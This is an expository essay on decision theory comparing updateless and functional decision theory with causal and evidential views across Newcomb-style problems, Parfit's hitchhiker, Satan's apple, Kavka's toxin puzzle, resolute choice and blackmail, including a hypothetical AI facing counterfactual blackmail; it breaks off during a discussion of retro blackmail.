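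The point about betrayal may matter more than they allow. If the hitchhiker cares about keeping her word, she has a reason to pay that concerns only her present situation, and the situation-based view lets her act on it. The case parallels the boxes only if she promised nothing, the driver just studied her face, and she cares only about her own life and money. Paying is then much less obviously right, so the story alone is not enough to support the updateless view.

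### From the best policy to the right act

The main argument for paying has three premises:

1. In the desert, before the driver has sized her up, the best policy for the hitchhiker is to pay on reaching town.
2. Nothing she has observed since shows that this was the wrong policy.
3. If a policy was the best one beforehand, and nothing observed since shows that it was wrong, the agent should do what it prescribes.

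So she should pay.

Both sides accept the first premise. CDT and EDT agents would each bind themselves to pay if they could, but for a CDT agent the timing matters. Once the driver has studied her, nothing she does can affect his decision, so she would no longer commit herself, even if he hadn't yet told her what he had decided. For a causal theorist, then, "beforehand" has to mean before the driver gathers his evidence. An EDT agent would normally still commit after that point, because committing would be good evidence that the driver had read her as someone who pays. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the internet forum where much of this debate took place, describes the same difference for counterfactual mugging.

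An observation cannot show that a policy was wrong if the policy already provided for it, and this supports the second premise. The hitchhiker does learn something important when she finds that she is safe, but she knew all along that she might reach town, and the figure of $989,010 already allows for the payment she would then make. A complete policy also covers surprises. If she considered in the desert that the driver might turn out to rescue everybody, her best policy is to keep the money if she discovers that he does.

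Abram Demski, who defends the updateless view, compares the agent who complains at this point to a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and says that the bet no longer looks rational. The comparison supports the second premise, since losing doesn't show that the bet was bad. It supports the third less, because the gambler has nothing left to decide. He would be in the hitchhiker's position only if he could refuse to pay his debt without consequences, and people would then disagree about him too.

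Critics reject the third premise. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* calls a plan rationally choosable if someone who could settle on a plan in advance, and be sure of following it, would rationally pick it. A plan is rationally implementable if, at each point along the way, the agent could rationally choose what it prescribes there. The third premise amounts to saying that choosable plans are always implementable. The situation-based view denies this, because it holds that paying is the wrong thing for the hitchhiker to do in town, even though it belongs to the plan he would rationally choose in the desert.

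In a related discussion, Schwarz finds that an attractive form of CDT breaks the link between choosable and implementable plans in a series of choices that begins with a variant of Newcomb's problem. So a causal theorist who rejects the third premise is not making a special exception for the hitchhiker case. But someone drawn to the premise could count the same finding against CDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the premise by arguing that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. MacDermott and colleagues add that an agent who does this gets the same results as one who was able to bind itself. A critic can answer that if the hitchhiker binds herself in the desert, the driver is likely to take her to town, whereas paying him in town gets her nothing. Both acts belong to the same policy, but the critic denies that an act should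 be judged by the policy it belongs to.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that an agent following the correct theory of choice will approve of using it. A CDT agent that foresees meeting predictors will want to change how it makes decisions as soon as it can, so they doubt that CDT is the right account of rationality. Some causal theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, agree that the agent will want to change but see nothing irrational in this.

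LessWrong presents the problem as one of conflicting desires over time, as when someone sets an early alarm in the evening and keeps pressing snooze in the morning. The two cases are only partly alike. The sleeper's preferences change just because it is morning, but the hitchhiker has learned that she is safe, and people are not usually at fault for changing their plans when they learn something. An updateless theorist can reply that the hitchhiker foresaw learning this and chose her policy with that in mind.

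One could also accept the same recommendations for reasons outside decision theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* defends them this way, by appealing to something like cooperation with one's past self. This may suit people who would pay the driver but agree with the critics about what maximises expected utility in town. However, the argument gives a hitchhiker who doesn't care what her past self wanted no reason to pay.

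### Paying not to know

Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument about information. Looking before choosing normally does no harm, because the agent can always ignore what it sees. For the woman with the umbrella, looking out of the window raises her highest expected utility from −2 to −1.3, a gain of 0.7.

An EDT agent that can't see inside the opaque box takes only that box and expects $990,000. If it looks inside first, it will take both boxes whatever it finds. The predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent expects only $11,000. It would therefore turn down a free look, and would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold if somebody were about to open the box in front of it.

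An updateless agent has no reason to wear the blindfold. Its best policy is worth $990,010 with the box open and $990,000 with the box closed. The extra $10 comes from taking the $1,000 on the rare occasions when the agent sees that the predictor has wrongly left the other box empty. An agent that looks can still follow any policy it could have followed without looking, so it can't expect to lose by looking unless somebody reacts to the fact that it looked.

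This argument is stronger against EDT than against the situation-based view as a whole. A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not it can see inside, so it wouldn't buy the blindfold either. An EDT theorist may answer that buying the blindfold is sensible in a strange world where a predictor has arranged matters so that well-informed agents do badly. But that answer is awkward for someone who defends taking only the opaque box on the grounds that agents who do so end up rich. MacDermott and colleagues note that the same argument can be used against EDT when the boxes are transparent.

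Yudkowsky and Soares think the arguments from binding and information both rest on the fact that agents who leave the thousand can expect more utility. On this view, neither argument gives independent support, and both depend on whether the utility an agent can expect is the right measure of rational choice.

### Turning the argument into a procedure

An agent that accepts these arguments still needs a way to find the best policy. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1994 for making decisions by comparing whole policies. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) introduced the version of the transparent boxes problem in which the predictor forecasts the response to a full box. Much of the later work took place on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in February 2009. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging on 19 March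 that year, and Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the first description of what became updateless decision theory (UDT), on 13 August. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits Dai and Nesov as co-inventors. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* set out the central idea in 2015 under the name "policy selection", and Yudkowsky and Soares published functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017.

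Dai asked readers to imagine themselves as the decision program of an AI, which receives an input containing all its memories and observations and has to return an output. For each possible output, the program works out how the world would go if it returned that output for that input wherever anyone runs or predicts the program. It then weighs the results by its original probabilities, without updating them. Possible worlds that the output can't affect contribute the same amount to every option, so the program can leave them out of the comparison. Updating drops the worlds that the input rules out, which does no harm as long as the agent's choice makes no difference in them. In counterfactual mugging the choice does make a difference there, and an agent that updates ignores it.

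An agent of this kind still learns from experience. In one of Dai's examples, it watches somebody draw the balls one by one from an urn that starts with five red and five white. Before each draw, it states the probability that the next ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards it for accuracy. The policy with the highest average score is to state the share of red balls among those that remain, which is also what an agent that updated after each draw would do.

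MacAskill raised a doubt about this in an example that Demski discusses. Someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and finds she prefers hummus. If she goes by her earlier probabilities, it seems she should still order avocado. Demski replies that she should compare the policy of always ordering avocado with the policy of ordering whichever she turns out to prefer. Suppose she was 70% confident of preferring avocado, and the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. By her earlier probabilities, the first policy is worth 0.7 and the second is worth 1, so she follows the second and orders hummus.

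Dai's first version, now called UDT1, searched for the best output for the one input the agent had received. It could fail when the agent needed to coordinate with itself. Suppose somebody copies an agent, shows one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and asks each to say A or B. Each copy gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. The agent cares about the copies' total winnings.

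The copy that sees 1 considers saying A. The result depends on what the same program says on seeing 2. The copy doesn't know that, so it gives each answer a probability of one half. Saying A is then worth $10 on average, and so is saying B. The other copy finds the same tie. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, both copies say A and get nothing.

A UDT1 agent could succeed if it happened to start with the right beliefs, for instance that it would say B on seeing 2 and A on seeing 1, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that it has those beliefs. An example on LessWrong shows that the agent can go wrong even when one answer is plainly better. A UDT1 agent sees how a coin has landed and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets nothing if it would have asked for a different sum had the coin landed the other way. If it thinks the chance that it would have asked for $20 in the other case is less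 than one in three, it asks for $10.

Dai's solution, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010), was to choose the whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the revised procedure, UDT1.1, in formal terms. It has three steps:

1. List every policy, meaning every way of assigning an output to each possible input.
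2. Score each policy *f* by its expected utility, EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*). The sum runs over all possible histories *E*. *U*(*E*) is the utility of a history, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability that it would come about if the agent followed *f*.
3. Take the policy with the highest score, look up what it prescribes for the input actually received, and do that.

The agent doesn't use its observation until the third step, so the copies carry out the same calculation in the first two steps, whichever number they have seen. Of the four policies, the two that give the same letter for both numbers earn nothing, and the two that give different letters earn $20 each. The copies still face a tie, now between policies, but they break it in the same way. Both settle on "A for 1, B for 2", look up their own numbers, and collect the $20. In the coin example, the policy of asking for $20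 on either side has the highest score.

### Choosing a rule and setting the observation aside

MacDermott and colleagues use causal graphs to specify how an agent must change CDT or EDT to act as it would have bound itself to act. A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the "mechanised" version, each variable has a second variable attached that represents the rule determining its value. For the transparent boxes, the graph includes both the agent's act and its decision rule, such as "leave the thousand if the other box is full". The decision rule influences how the predictor makes her forecast, and the forecast determines what is in the other box. The agent sees the contents, and its rule then produces the act.

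They find that the agent must choose its decision rule instead of its act and must also stop conditioning on what it observes. An agent that makes only the first change still takes both boxes, because it sees a full box and compares rules only for that case.

Making only the second change doesn't help a CDT agent either. It then evaluates acts as if it didn't know what was in the box, but it imagines each act being set from outside, with everything earlier left unchanged, including its decision rule and the forecast. The chance of a full box is therefore the same for both acts, and taking both boxes is again worth $1,000 more. Only an agent that makes both changes counts the effect of its rule on the forecast, and it leaves the $1,000.

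### What functional decision theory adds

FDT combines this way of choosing with a claim about what depends on a decision. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function, and suppose that if the output were different, it would be different wherever anyone computes or accurately predicts that function. They compare the agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both show 7336, although neither affects the other.

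The analysis with mechanised graphs shows that an updateless agent doesn't need this claim about functions to leave the thousand, because its rule physically influences the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues also describe a version of FDT that keeps the claim but updates on observations, and it takes both boxes. The claim makes a difference in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the FDT agent cooperates because it treats the twin's choice as another output of the same function.

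The claim is hard to make precise. A function's output for a given input is logically necessary, so an agent that asks what would happen if its function gave another output is asking about something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Schwarz objects that they don't say how to calculate probabilities under an impossible supposition, and MacAskill concludes that FDT is less a theory than a "promissory note". Demski agrees that the difficulty is grave, though he thinks CDT must eventually face it too. He replies that UDT has a clear standard, the expected utility of policies under the prior, and that applying it to one agent in a decision tree requires no exotic suppositions. The forum post *SUDT* gives a simple version of UDT in which the description of a problem includes the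 outcome of every policy in every possible world. The hitchhiker's problem needs only two worlds, one in which the driver reads her correctly and one in which he doesn't, so her two policies give four outcomes, from which the earlier sums follow. Someone still has to specify those outcomes. The hitchhiker's follow from how the driver makes his judgement, but specifying the twins' means deciding whether one twin's choice would change along with the other's, which is what FDT's critics want explained.

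## Positions in between: binding, resolve and good dispositions

The payoffs in the hitchhiker case show that it is good to be a person who pays. A theorist can accept that and still deny that paying is rational once the hitchhiker has reached town. Some who take this view say she needs the power to bind herself while in the desert. Others say that a plan she made there can give her a reason to pay, or that paying is irrational but comes from an excellent disposition.

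### Satan's apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argue in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003) that perfectly rational agents can incur a sure loss only because they can't bind themselves. One of their examples needs no predictor, and Meacham works through it in detail in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010).

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that after two minutes he has offered her every piece. The first is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on, which makes the whole apple worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, which is worth 10 to her. If she accepts only finitely many, she stays. She knows all this, and her choice about one piece has no influence on her choices about the others.

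Take any one piece. If Eve is going to accept infinitely many of the others, she will lose Eden anyway, and she may as well have the extra bite. If she is going to accept only finitely many others, one more keeps the number finite, so again she may as well have it. Accepting is better in both cases. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she accepts them all and ends up with

(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) − 10 = 1 − 10 = −9

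Refusing everything would have given her 0, and stopping after ten pieces would have given her about 0.999.

If there were only a hundred pieces and Eve lost Eden only by eating them all, she would eat ninety-nine and refuse the last. With infinitely many there is no last piece, and no single refusal can save her. Foresight doesn't help either, because she can't stop the offers. If she foresees that she will accept infinitely many later pieces, refusing this one only means she eats less apple. Gustafsson shows that foresight can protect an agent from an infinite series of tempting trades, but in his series one refusal ends the trading and lets the agent keep what it has gained so far. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares agents like Eve to people whose preferences run in a circle, because an exploiter could use such offers as a money pump even though her preferences have no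 obvious fault.

Now suppose that with each piece Satan also lets Eve bind herself to any set of later choices. She can then commit to taking the first hundred pieces and no more, which lets her keep both Eden and nearly all of the apple. No such plan is best, since a plan with one more piece is always slightly better. Meacham therefore assumes that an agent may settle for a plan that comes close enough to the limit.

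Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve's reasoning is sound and that she is unlucky to lack a useful ability. They also reject special rules for whole sequences of choices. People face decisions one at a time, and in their view an agent whose every choice is rational cannot be faulted. A hitchhiker who dies in the desert because she would not have paid could likewise be described as harmed by her situation rather than by faulty reasoning.

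### Whether the lack of binding is an excuse

According to Meacham, being able to bind oneself could mean having extra options, each of which leads straight to the outcome that a whole course of action would have produced. It could also mean having extra willpower, so that one carries out whatever one plans. He thinks Arntzenius and colleagues must mean extra options. Willpower alone wouldn't help an Eve who always follows CDT, because she would plan to take every piece and then stick to her plan.

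He extracts from their argument what he calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, if a theory of choice has counterintuitive results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against the theory. The principle would also excuse EDT for recommending both transparent boxes, since an EDT agent with the power to bind itself would commit, before looking, to leaving the thousand. It would not excuse CDT for recommending both boxes in the opaque problem if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, because nothing the agent does can influence that forecast.

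Meacham rejects the principle by comparing it with a similar excuse. In Death in Damascus, a man must spend tomorrow in Aleppo or Damascus, and Death, a very reliable predictor, has already written down the city where he will look for him. A CDT agent can't settle on either city, because deciding on one gives it reason to think that Death is waiting there, and it then prefers the other. A defender of CDT might say that the trouble disappears if the man can leave the choice to a coin that Death can't predict. That is true, and the coin raises his chance of survival from almost nothing to a half. But it also gives him a different and much easier problem, and doing well there doesn't justify how CDT handles the original. Meacham thinks the same is true of an Eve who can bind herself.

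He does accept the weaker claim that if no theory could avoid a bad result without binding, nobody should hold that result against any particular theory. But this doesn't protect CDT or EDT, because he can describe a theory that keeps Eve out of trouble without binding.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz is inclined to think that ideally rational agents need to be able to bind themselves, just as he has argued that they need to be able to randomise. But he adds that a bound agent carries out its plan like an automaton and makes no decision when the time comes. An ideally rational agent might therefore end up with one box, though in his view nobody can rationally decide to take only one.

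Binding itself isn't always worthwhile for an agent that can do so, either. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a two-stage Newcomb problem. First the agent takes one box or two, or lets a coin decide. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if and only if the predictor expected the agent to take one box. She always predicts the agent's choice correctly, but she can't predict the coin. Then, before anyone opens the opaque box, the agent has to bet on whether she correctly predicted how many boxes it took. A bet that she did wins $25 if correct and loses $75 if not, while a bet that she didn't wins $75 if correct and loses $25 if not.

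On the form of CDT that Schwarz considers, an agent picks the best of the options it could still endorse after choosing them. If it makes the two choices separately, it can take one box and then bet that the predictor was right, for a total of $125. If it has to choose a whole plan, it can't settle on that one, because planning to take one box would make it sure that the $100 is in the box, and it would then rather take both boxes and bet that the predictor was wrong, for $175. Every other plan that doesn't use the coin has the same problem. The only plan it can settle on is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor, which is worth $75 on average, $50 less than it gets by choosing separately.

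### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

Meacham replies to the Binding Principle with cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do if it had been able to. A strategy, in this theory, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. The theory scores strategies by their expected utility under the agent's initial probabilities, much as UDT1.1 scores policies, and it also uses the agent's initial utilities. The probability of an outcome given a strategy can be read causally or evidentially. The agent then follows a strategy with the highest score, or one close enough to the limit. This is essentially the updateless view under another name, and it appeared in a philosophy journal in 2010, the year Dai revised UDT.

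Eve doesn't need willpower, foresight or an earlier promise to follow this theory. It permits her to stop eating at some point because some high-scoring strategy stops there.

A natural objection is that the agent should act on her present probabilities rather than her initial ones. Meacham answers that if "should" means maximising expected utility by present probabilities, the objection assumes what he disputes. The theory still uses what the agent has learned, as he points out, and so does UDT.

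He thinks the theory is justified by its intuitively correct verdicts. This defence is risky because, by his own account, the theory has counterintuitive results too. On the evidential version, for example, an agent facing transparent boxes leaves the thousand even though it can see that the other box is full. Someone who judges theories by their verdicts may well count this case against the theory, even if they count Satan's apple in its favour.

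Meacham mentions another problem. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar, but she expects to start drinking if she goes. Suppose an evening there without a drink is worth 10 to her, an evening at home 5, and an evening of drinking −20. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. But the strategy is worth 10 only if she is sure to follow it. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that she will drink, the expected value of going is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −14, which is worse than staying home.

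### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Writers on sequences of choices call someone who plans in this way naive. A naive chooser starts on the best available plan without asking whether he will later depart from it. Gustafsson distinguishes him from a myopic chooser, who treats each choice as though it were the only one he will ever make. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, uses the two words for the same approach, and in many examples they do lead to the same outcome.

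In one of these examples, from Hammond, a man is thinking of trying an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. But once he has started, he will be addicted and prefer to go on. A naive chooser plans to stop, doesn't, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser works out which plans he would really follow, finds that stopping isn't among them, and never starts. A resolute chooser plans to stop and then does, although by then he would rather continue.

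The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice. As Lotito explains it, a resolute agent acts on the evaluation it made at the start, even when the plan calls for something it would now rather not do. A resolute hitchhiker pays, while a sophisticated one foresees that she won't pay, and she probably never leaves the desert.

David Gauthier's constrained maximisation is close to this. A constrained maximiser pursues its own interests, but only in ways that are compatible with commitments it had good reason to make. Gauthier developed the idea mainly for agreements between people. Gustafsson reports a 1996 test of Gauthier's for whether a plan is still worth carrying out. The agent compares following the plan now with the prospect it would have faced if it had never adopted the plan. If the hitchhiker pays in town, she has her life minus the payment, which is worth $999,000. Without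 the plan, her prospect in the desert was worth $10,000, so she pays.

This test gives different answers from the updateless view when a good plan turns out badly through bad luck. In MacAskill's bomb example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right one costs $100. The left one is free, but it holds a lethal bomb if a predictor expected the agent to take the right one. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. An agent whose policy is to take the left box whatever it sees almost always saves $100. If it sees a bomb there, then under functional decision theory it should still take the left box and die. By Gauthier's test it may abandon the plan, since without the plan it would have lost only $100.

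### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 Gregory Kavka published a puzzle that separates these positions well. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. If you do, the money will be in your account hours before the time to drink it, and you will still be free to change your mind. Let the million be worth 100 and the day of illness −10.

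Kavka thought that a rational person would get nothing. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this at midnight, so you know that you won't drink, and you can't intend to do something you know you won't do. This is how a sophisticated chooser reasons, whereas a resolute chooser or a constrained maximiser forms the intention, drinks, and ends up with 90.

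The naive chooser does best. He sees that intending to drink and then drinking is worth 90, sincerely adopts that plan, and collects the million. The next afternoon he sees no reason to drink, so he doesn't, and he keeps the full 100. He succeeds because the billionaire tests what he intends and not what he will do. A driver who could read only the hitchhiker's present sincerity would also give a naive passenger a ride, mistakenly expecting her to pay, but a driver who could predict her conduct would leave her behind.

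Another response, which Derek Parfit called "rational irrationality", is that it can be rational to turn yourself into someone who will drink, even though drinking will be irrational when you do it. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill takes a similar view but objects to the phrase, because no single thing is both rational and irrational; the disposition is rational but the act isn't. He proposes global causal decision theory, which applies the standard of CDT separately to acts, dispositions, rules and anything else we might evaluate. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can then be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because other people can tell what sort of person you are.

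| Position | Result | What it implies about drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Naive choice | 100 | He plans to drink but sees no reason to when the time comes |
| Sophisticated choice | 0 | Irrational, so he can't intend it |
| Binding, where it is possible | 90 | He drinks without deciding to |
| Resolute choice, constrained maximisation | 90 | Rational, because of the plan |
| Rational irrationality, global CDT | 90, for those with the right disposition | An irrational act from a rational disposition |
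| Cohesive decision theory | 90 | Rational, with or without a plan |

Global CDT has a difficulty with timing. Before midnight, the disposition with the best effects is a disposition to drink. By the next afternoon the money is safe, and as far as this toxin is concerned, the best disposition from then on is a disposition not to drink. An agent that could change its dispositions at will would therefore change this one then, and if it foresaw the change at midnight, it would be unable to form the intention to drink. So global CDT secures the 90 only for agents whose dispositions are hard to change, and for them a disposition has much the same effect as binding. MacAskill's examples of honesty and loyalty fit this well, since people can't drop these traits for an afternoon.

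### What adopting a plan is supposed to change

Gustafsson begins his case against resolute choice by asking how adopting a plan can make a difference later. He finds six accounts in the literature and rejects all of them as defences against money pumps.

The boldest account is that the agent follows the plan although it prefers not to. Gustafsson rejects this because, as in Frieda's case, he thinks it is irrational to act against one's preferences. A second account is that adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that by the afternoon it wants to drink. He answers that if people have to change their preferences to avoid exploitation, that suggests something was wrong with the old ones. A third is that the plan takes away the agent's ability to do anything else. But people who have made plans can usually still break them, and where they can't, adopting the plan was an extra option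 that the original problem didn't include.

Two more accounts give the agent a wish to stick to its plans, either as a preference about its own preferences or as part of how it describes the outcomes. Gustafsson replies that such a wish belongs with the agent's other preferences, where his ban on caring about earlier plans for their own sake rules it out. On the last account, the plan determines the choice only when the agent doesn't prefer to depart from it, so the account doesn't help someone who would much rather not drink.

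Some of these objections are weaker outside money pumps. Frieda's preferences between gambles get her into trouble by themselves, so it is reasonable to ask whether they are irrational. The person facing the toxin just likes money and dislikes being ill. If the billionaire's offer requires him to change those preferences to win the million, that doesn't show they were irrational. A resolute chooser could accept the second account here, although changing one's preferences on purpose also looks like an extra option that the original problem didn't include.

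Gauthier's test gives him a reply to the first objection. Drinking serves the agent's ends because it leaves him with 90, whereas he would have had 0 if he had never adopted the plan. Gustafsson answers that this comparison was good at midnight but is out of date by the afternoon. By then the money is in the bank, so not drinking would leave the agent with 100 and no illness. A defender of Gauthier can correctly say that this answer relies on comparing only the options that are still open, which is the standard in dispute. But he must still give the agent a reason to use the older comparison.

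Gustafsson seems right that adopting a plan can't create such a reason by itself, since people also adopt foolish plans. Gauthier's test rules out many of those, but then the reason comes almost entirely from the plan's benefit, not from adopting it. It becomes hard to see why two agents facing equally full boxes should choose differently just because one once made a plan and the other was never told there was anything to plan for.

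### Agents that never had the chance

In the usual versions of Newcomb's problem, the agent first hears about the prediction after the predictor has made it. It is then too late for the agent to bind itself, so Arntzenius and colleagues hold that it is rational to take both boxes, even when the agent faces a full box. McClennen's and Gauthier's proposals give the agent no reason to do otherwise because, as Meacham observes, they require an earlier commitment, which this agent hasn't made. Under global CDT, taking both is the right act whatever the agent's disposition, though an agent disposed to leave the thousand will probably leave it. Leaving the thousand is rational for an agent with no warning, plan or promise only under cohesive decision theory and the updateless view.

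An agent might try to close the gap by committing early, before hearing of any particular predictor. Schwarz reports that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn recommends this for Newcomb's problem. Schwarz doubts that anyone can tell whether it would be beneficial, since the agent might instead meet a predictor who rewards people disposed to take both boxes.

Early commitment also has a limit, which is easiest to see in a CDT agent that can rewrite its own program. Arbital's *Son of CDT* is named after the successor such an agent would write. Suppose the agent learns at 7 a.m. that it will face two separate Newcomb problems with opaque boxes at noon. One predictor studied it at 6 a.m. and has already filled her boxes. The other will study it at 8 a.m. Both are right 99% of the time about what the agent, rewritten or not, will do at noon.

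The agent compares possible programs by their causal effects. What it writes now will influence the 8 a.m. forecast, so with that predictor a program that takes one box is worth $990,000 and one that takes both is worth $11,000. Nothing it writes can influence the 6 a.m. forecast, so with that predictor a program that takes both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever the opaque box contains. The agent therefore writes a successor that takes one box from the later predictor and both from the earlier one. The earlier predictor will most likely have predicted this, so the successor can expect about $1,001,000 in total. An agent that took one box in each problem could expect $1,980,000.

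The time of a forecast matters only because it usually shows whether the rewriting can influence it. Suppose a third predictor copied the old program at 6 a.m. and works out her forecast from the copy at 8. The rewriting can't affect her forecast either, so the successor takes both of her boxes. A CDT agent that rewrites itself therefore takes one box only when the rewriting can influence the forecast, and otherwise takes both as CDT always did, so it doesn't become an updateless agent.

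An EDT agent can do better here because it would still commit itself after a predictor has studied it, as long as it doesn't yet know what is in the box. Meacham points out that this can also fail. If an agent's initial beliefs already include what the boxes contain, it never had a chance to bind itself to taking one box before knowing the contents, so it takes both.

### A separate theory of commitment

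The idea of paying the driver out of cooperation with one's past self comes from a July 2026 proposal on LessWrong. According to the proposal, defenders of updateless choice should stop presenting it as an account of rational acts. Decision theory would still study which acts are rational, and a second field, "commitment theory", would study what agents should bind their future selves to do, including things that will be irrational when the time comes. Everyone should now make one general commitment, to act in every situation as it would have been good to have committed to act. Someone who has made this commitment will pay the driver and leave the thousand, and can still call both acts irrational.

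This removes the part of the dispute that is about the word "rational". Someone can call paying irrational and still agree that a well-prepared agent pays.

The proposal is less successful in claiming that the general commitment is good by definition. For a CDT agent, a commitment made today is good only as far as it can influence somebody's forecast. Extending it to cover the 6 a.m. predictor costs the agent $1,000 and brings it nothing. The old disagreement between causal and updateless reasoning therefore remains, as a disagreement about how far back the commitment should reach. The proposal's defence is that hardly anyone has had a predictor study them closely enough for this to matter. That may be a good enough answer for people deciding how to live, but it doesn't settle which of the two commitments is correct.

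It is also unclear what the commitment does to the person who makes it. If it fixes her later acts, she is bound and has nothing left to decide. If it only gives her a strong inclination, she can still ask in front of the full box whether to keep the commitment, and each side will give her the same answer as before. And an agent that reaches the full box without having made a commitment is not helped by being told that it should have made one. Making it now would cost $1,000 and could not put more money in the box, so this agent needs the argument that commitment theory was meant to replace.

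## Blackmail: when refusing is the better policy

Under the formula for scoring policies, whether an updateless agent should pay a blackmailer depends on how much blackmailers ask for and how often they misjudge their victims. A blackmail victim suffers when somebody expects her to give up money, whereas the agent in the box and hitchhiker problems benefits from that expectation. This difference is a reason to refuse, but it doesn't establish that an updateless agent should never pay.

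### What refusal has to achieve

In Schwarz's example, Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy, who knows about it, can demand hush money. If he refuses and exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret comes out too and both suffer, so he would rather pay. Stormy makes her demand only if she predicts that he will pay. Donald will never face such a choice again, so a reputation for refusing would not help him.

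Let *D* be the demand and *L* the loss from refusing it. Suppose that blackmailers threaten people who would pay with probability *p*, and people who would refuse with probability *q*. If blackmailers keep quiet once they have the money, and people who receive no threat lose nothing, the two policies are worth

Paying: −*p* × *D*

Refusing: −*q* × *L*

Refusing is the better policy only when *qL* is less than *pD*. If the loss is a hundred times the demand, for example, refusers must receive threats less than a hundredth as often as payers do.

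In Schwarz's version of the case, the victim can avoid ruin by paying $1 once, and Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. He doesn't say how often the blackmailer mistakenly threatens someone who would refuse, or put a dollar value on ruin, so the figures here are not his. Suppose ruin costs $1,000,000 and everyone who would pay is threatened. The policy of paying then costs $1, so refusing is better only if fewer than one in a million refusers are threatened. If the blackmailer mistakenly threatens one refuser in a thousand, refusing costs $1,000 on average, and an updateless agent would pay the $1.

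So the updateless view doesn't imply that one should never pay. Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer predicts almost perfectly, because a victim who refuses risks $1,000,000 to save $1. With the transparent boxes, a predictor barely better than chance was enough to make leaving the thousand the better policy, because the agent gave up only $1,000 for a better chance of $1,000,000.

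Now suppose that the blackmailer wrongly threatens only one refuser in ten million. Ten million people who would pay lose $10 million in total, while ten million who would refuse can expect to lose $1 million in total, all of it falling on one person. That person knows that paying a dollar would end the threat, but on the updateless view she should still refuse. A more accurate blackmailer puts fewer people in her position, but that doesn't make their refusal look any more sensible to Schwarz.

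### A threat that nobody can withdraw

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a case with a much larger demand, called counterfactual blackmail. An AI system has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code and can use it to predict the system's behaviour perfectly. She has also written a virus that would crash the market, costing her and the system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the system can stop it only by sending her $100 million. She is very cautious, so she releases the virus only if she is quite sure that the system will pay.

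Once the virus is out, a CDT agent compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million and pays. An EDT agent that has seen the virus does the same. The researcher foresees this, so she releases the virus. If the system's policy is to refuse, she foresees that too and doesn't release it, so the system loses nothing.

The paper assumes perfect prediction, but refusing would remain the better policy even if the researcher often made mistakes. The demand is two-thirds of the loss, so if she threatens every system that would pay, refusing is better as long as she threatens fewer than two-thirds of those that would refuse. The corresponding limit for Schwarz's victim was one in a million.

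The virus is designed so that nobody can withdraw the threat, so the system knows exactly what refusing will cost. If the researcher could stop the virus, she would want to do so after a refusal, to save her own $150 million. The system might then refuse just because it doubted the threat, and both views could endorse that.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar case with a smaller demand and consider what happens if the blackmailer can make mistakes. Her program will publish information that costs both parties $1,000,000 unless the victim sends $1,000. If she wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses, even while holding the letter and knowing that she has misjudged it. At 0.11% the average cost is $1,100 and the agent pays. (The paper gives the second rate as 0.011%, apparently a slip, since the cost would then be only $110.)

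These calculations all assume that a policy of refusing affects the forecast. Retro blackmail, a variant in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, shows what happens when an agent doubts this. The researcher copies the system's original code. The system then gets a chance to rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. She has to predict from the old code how it will use that chance.

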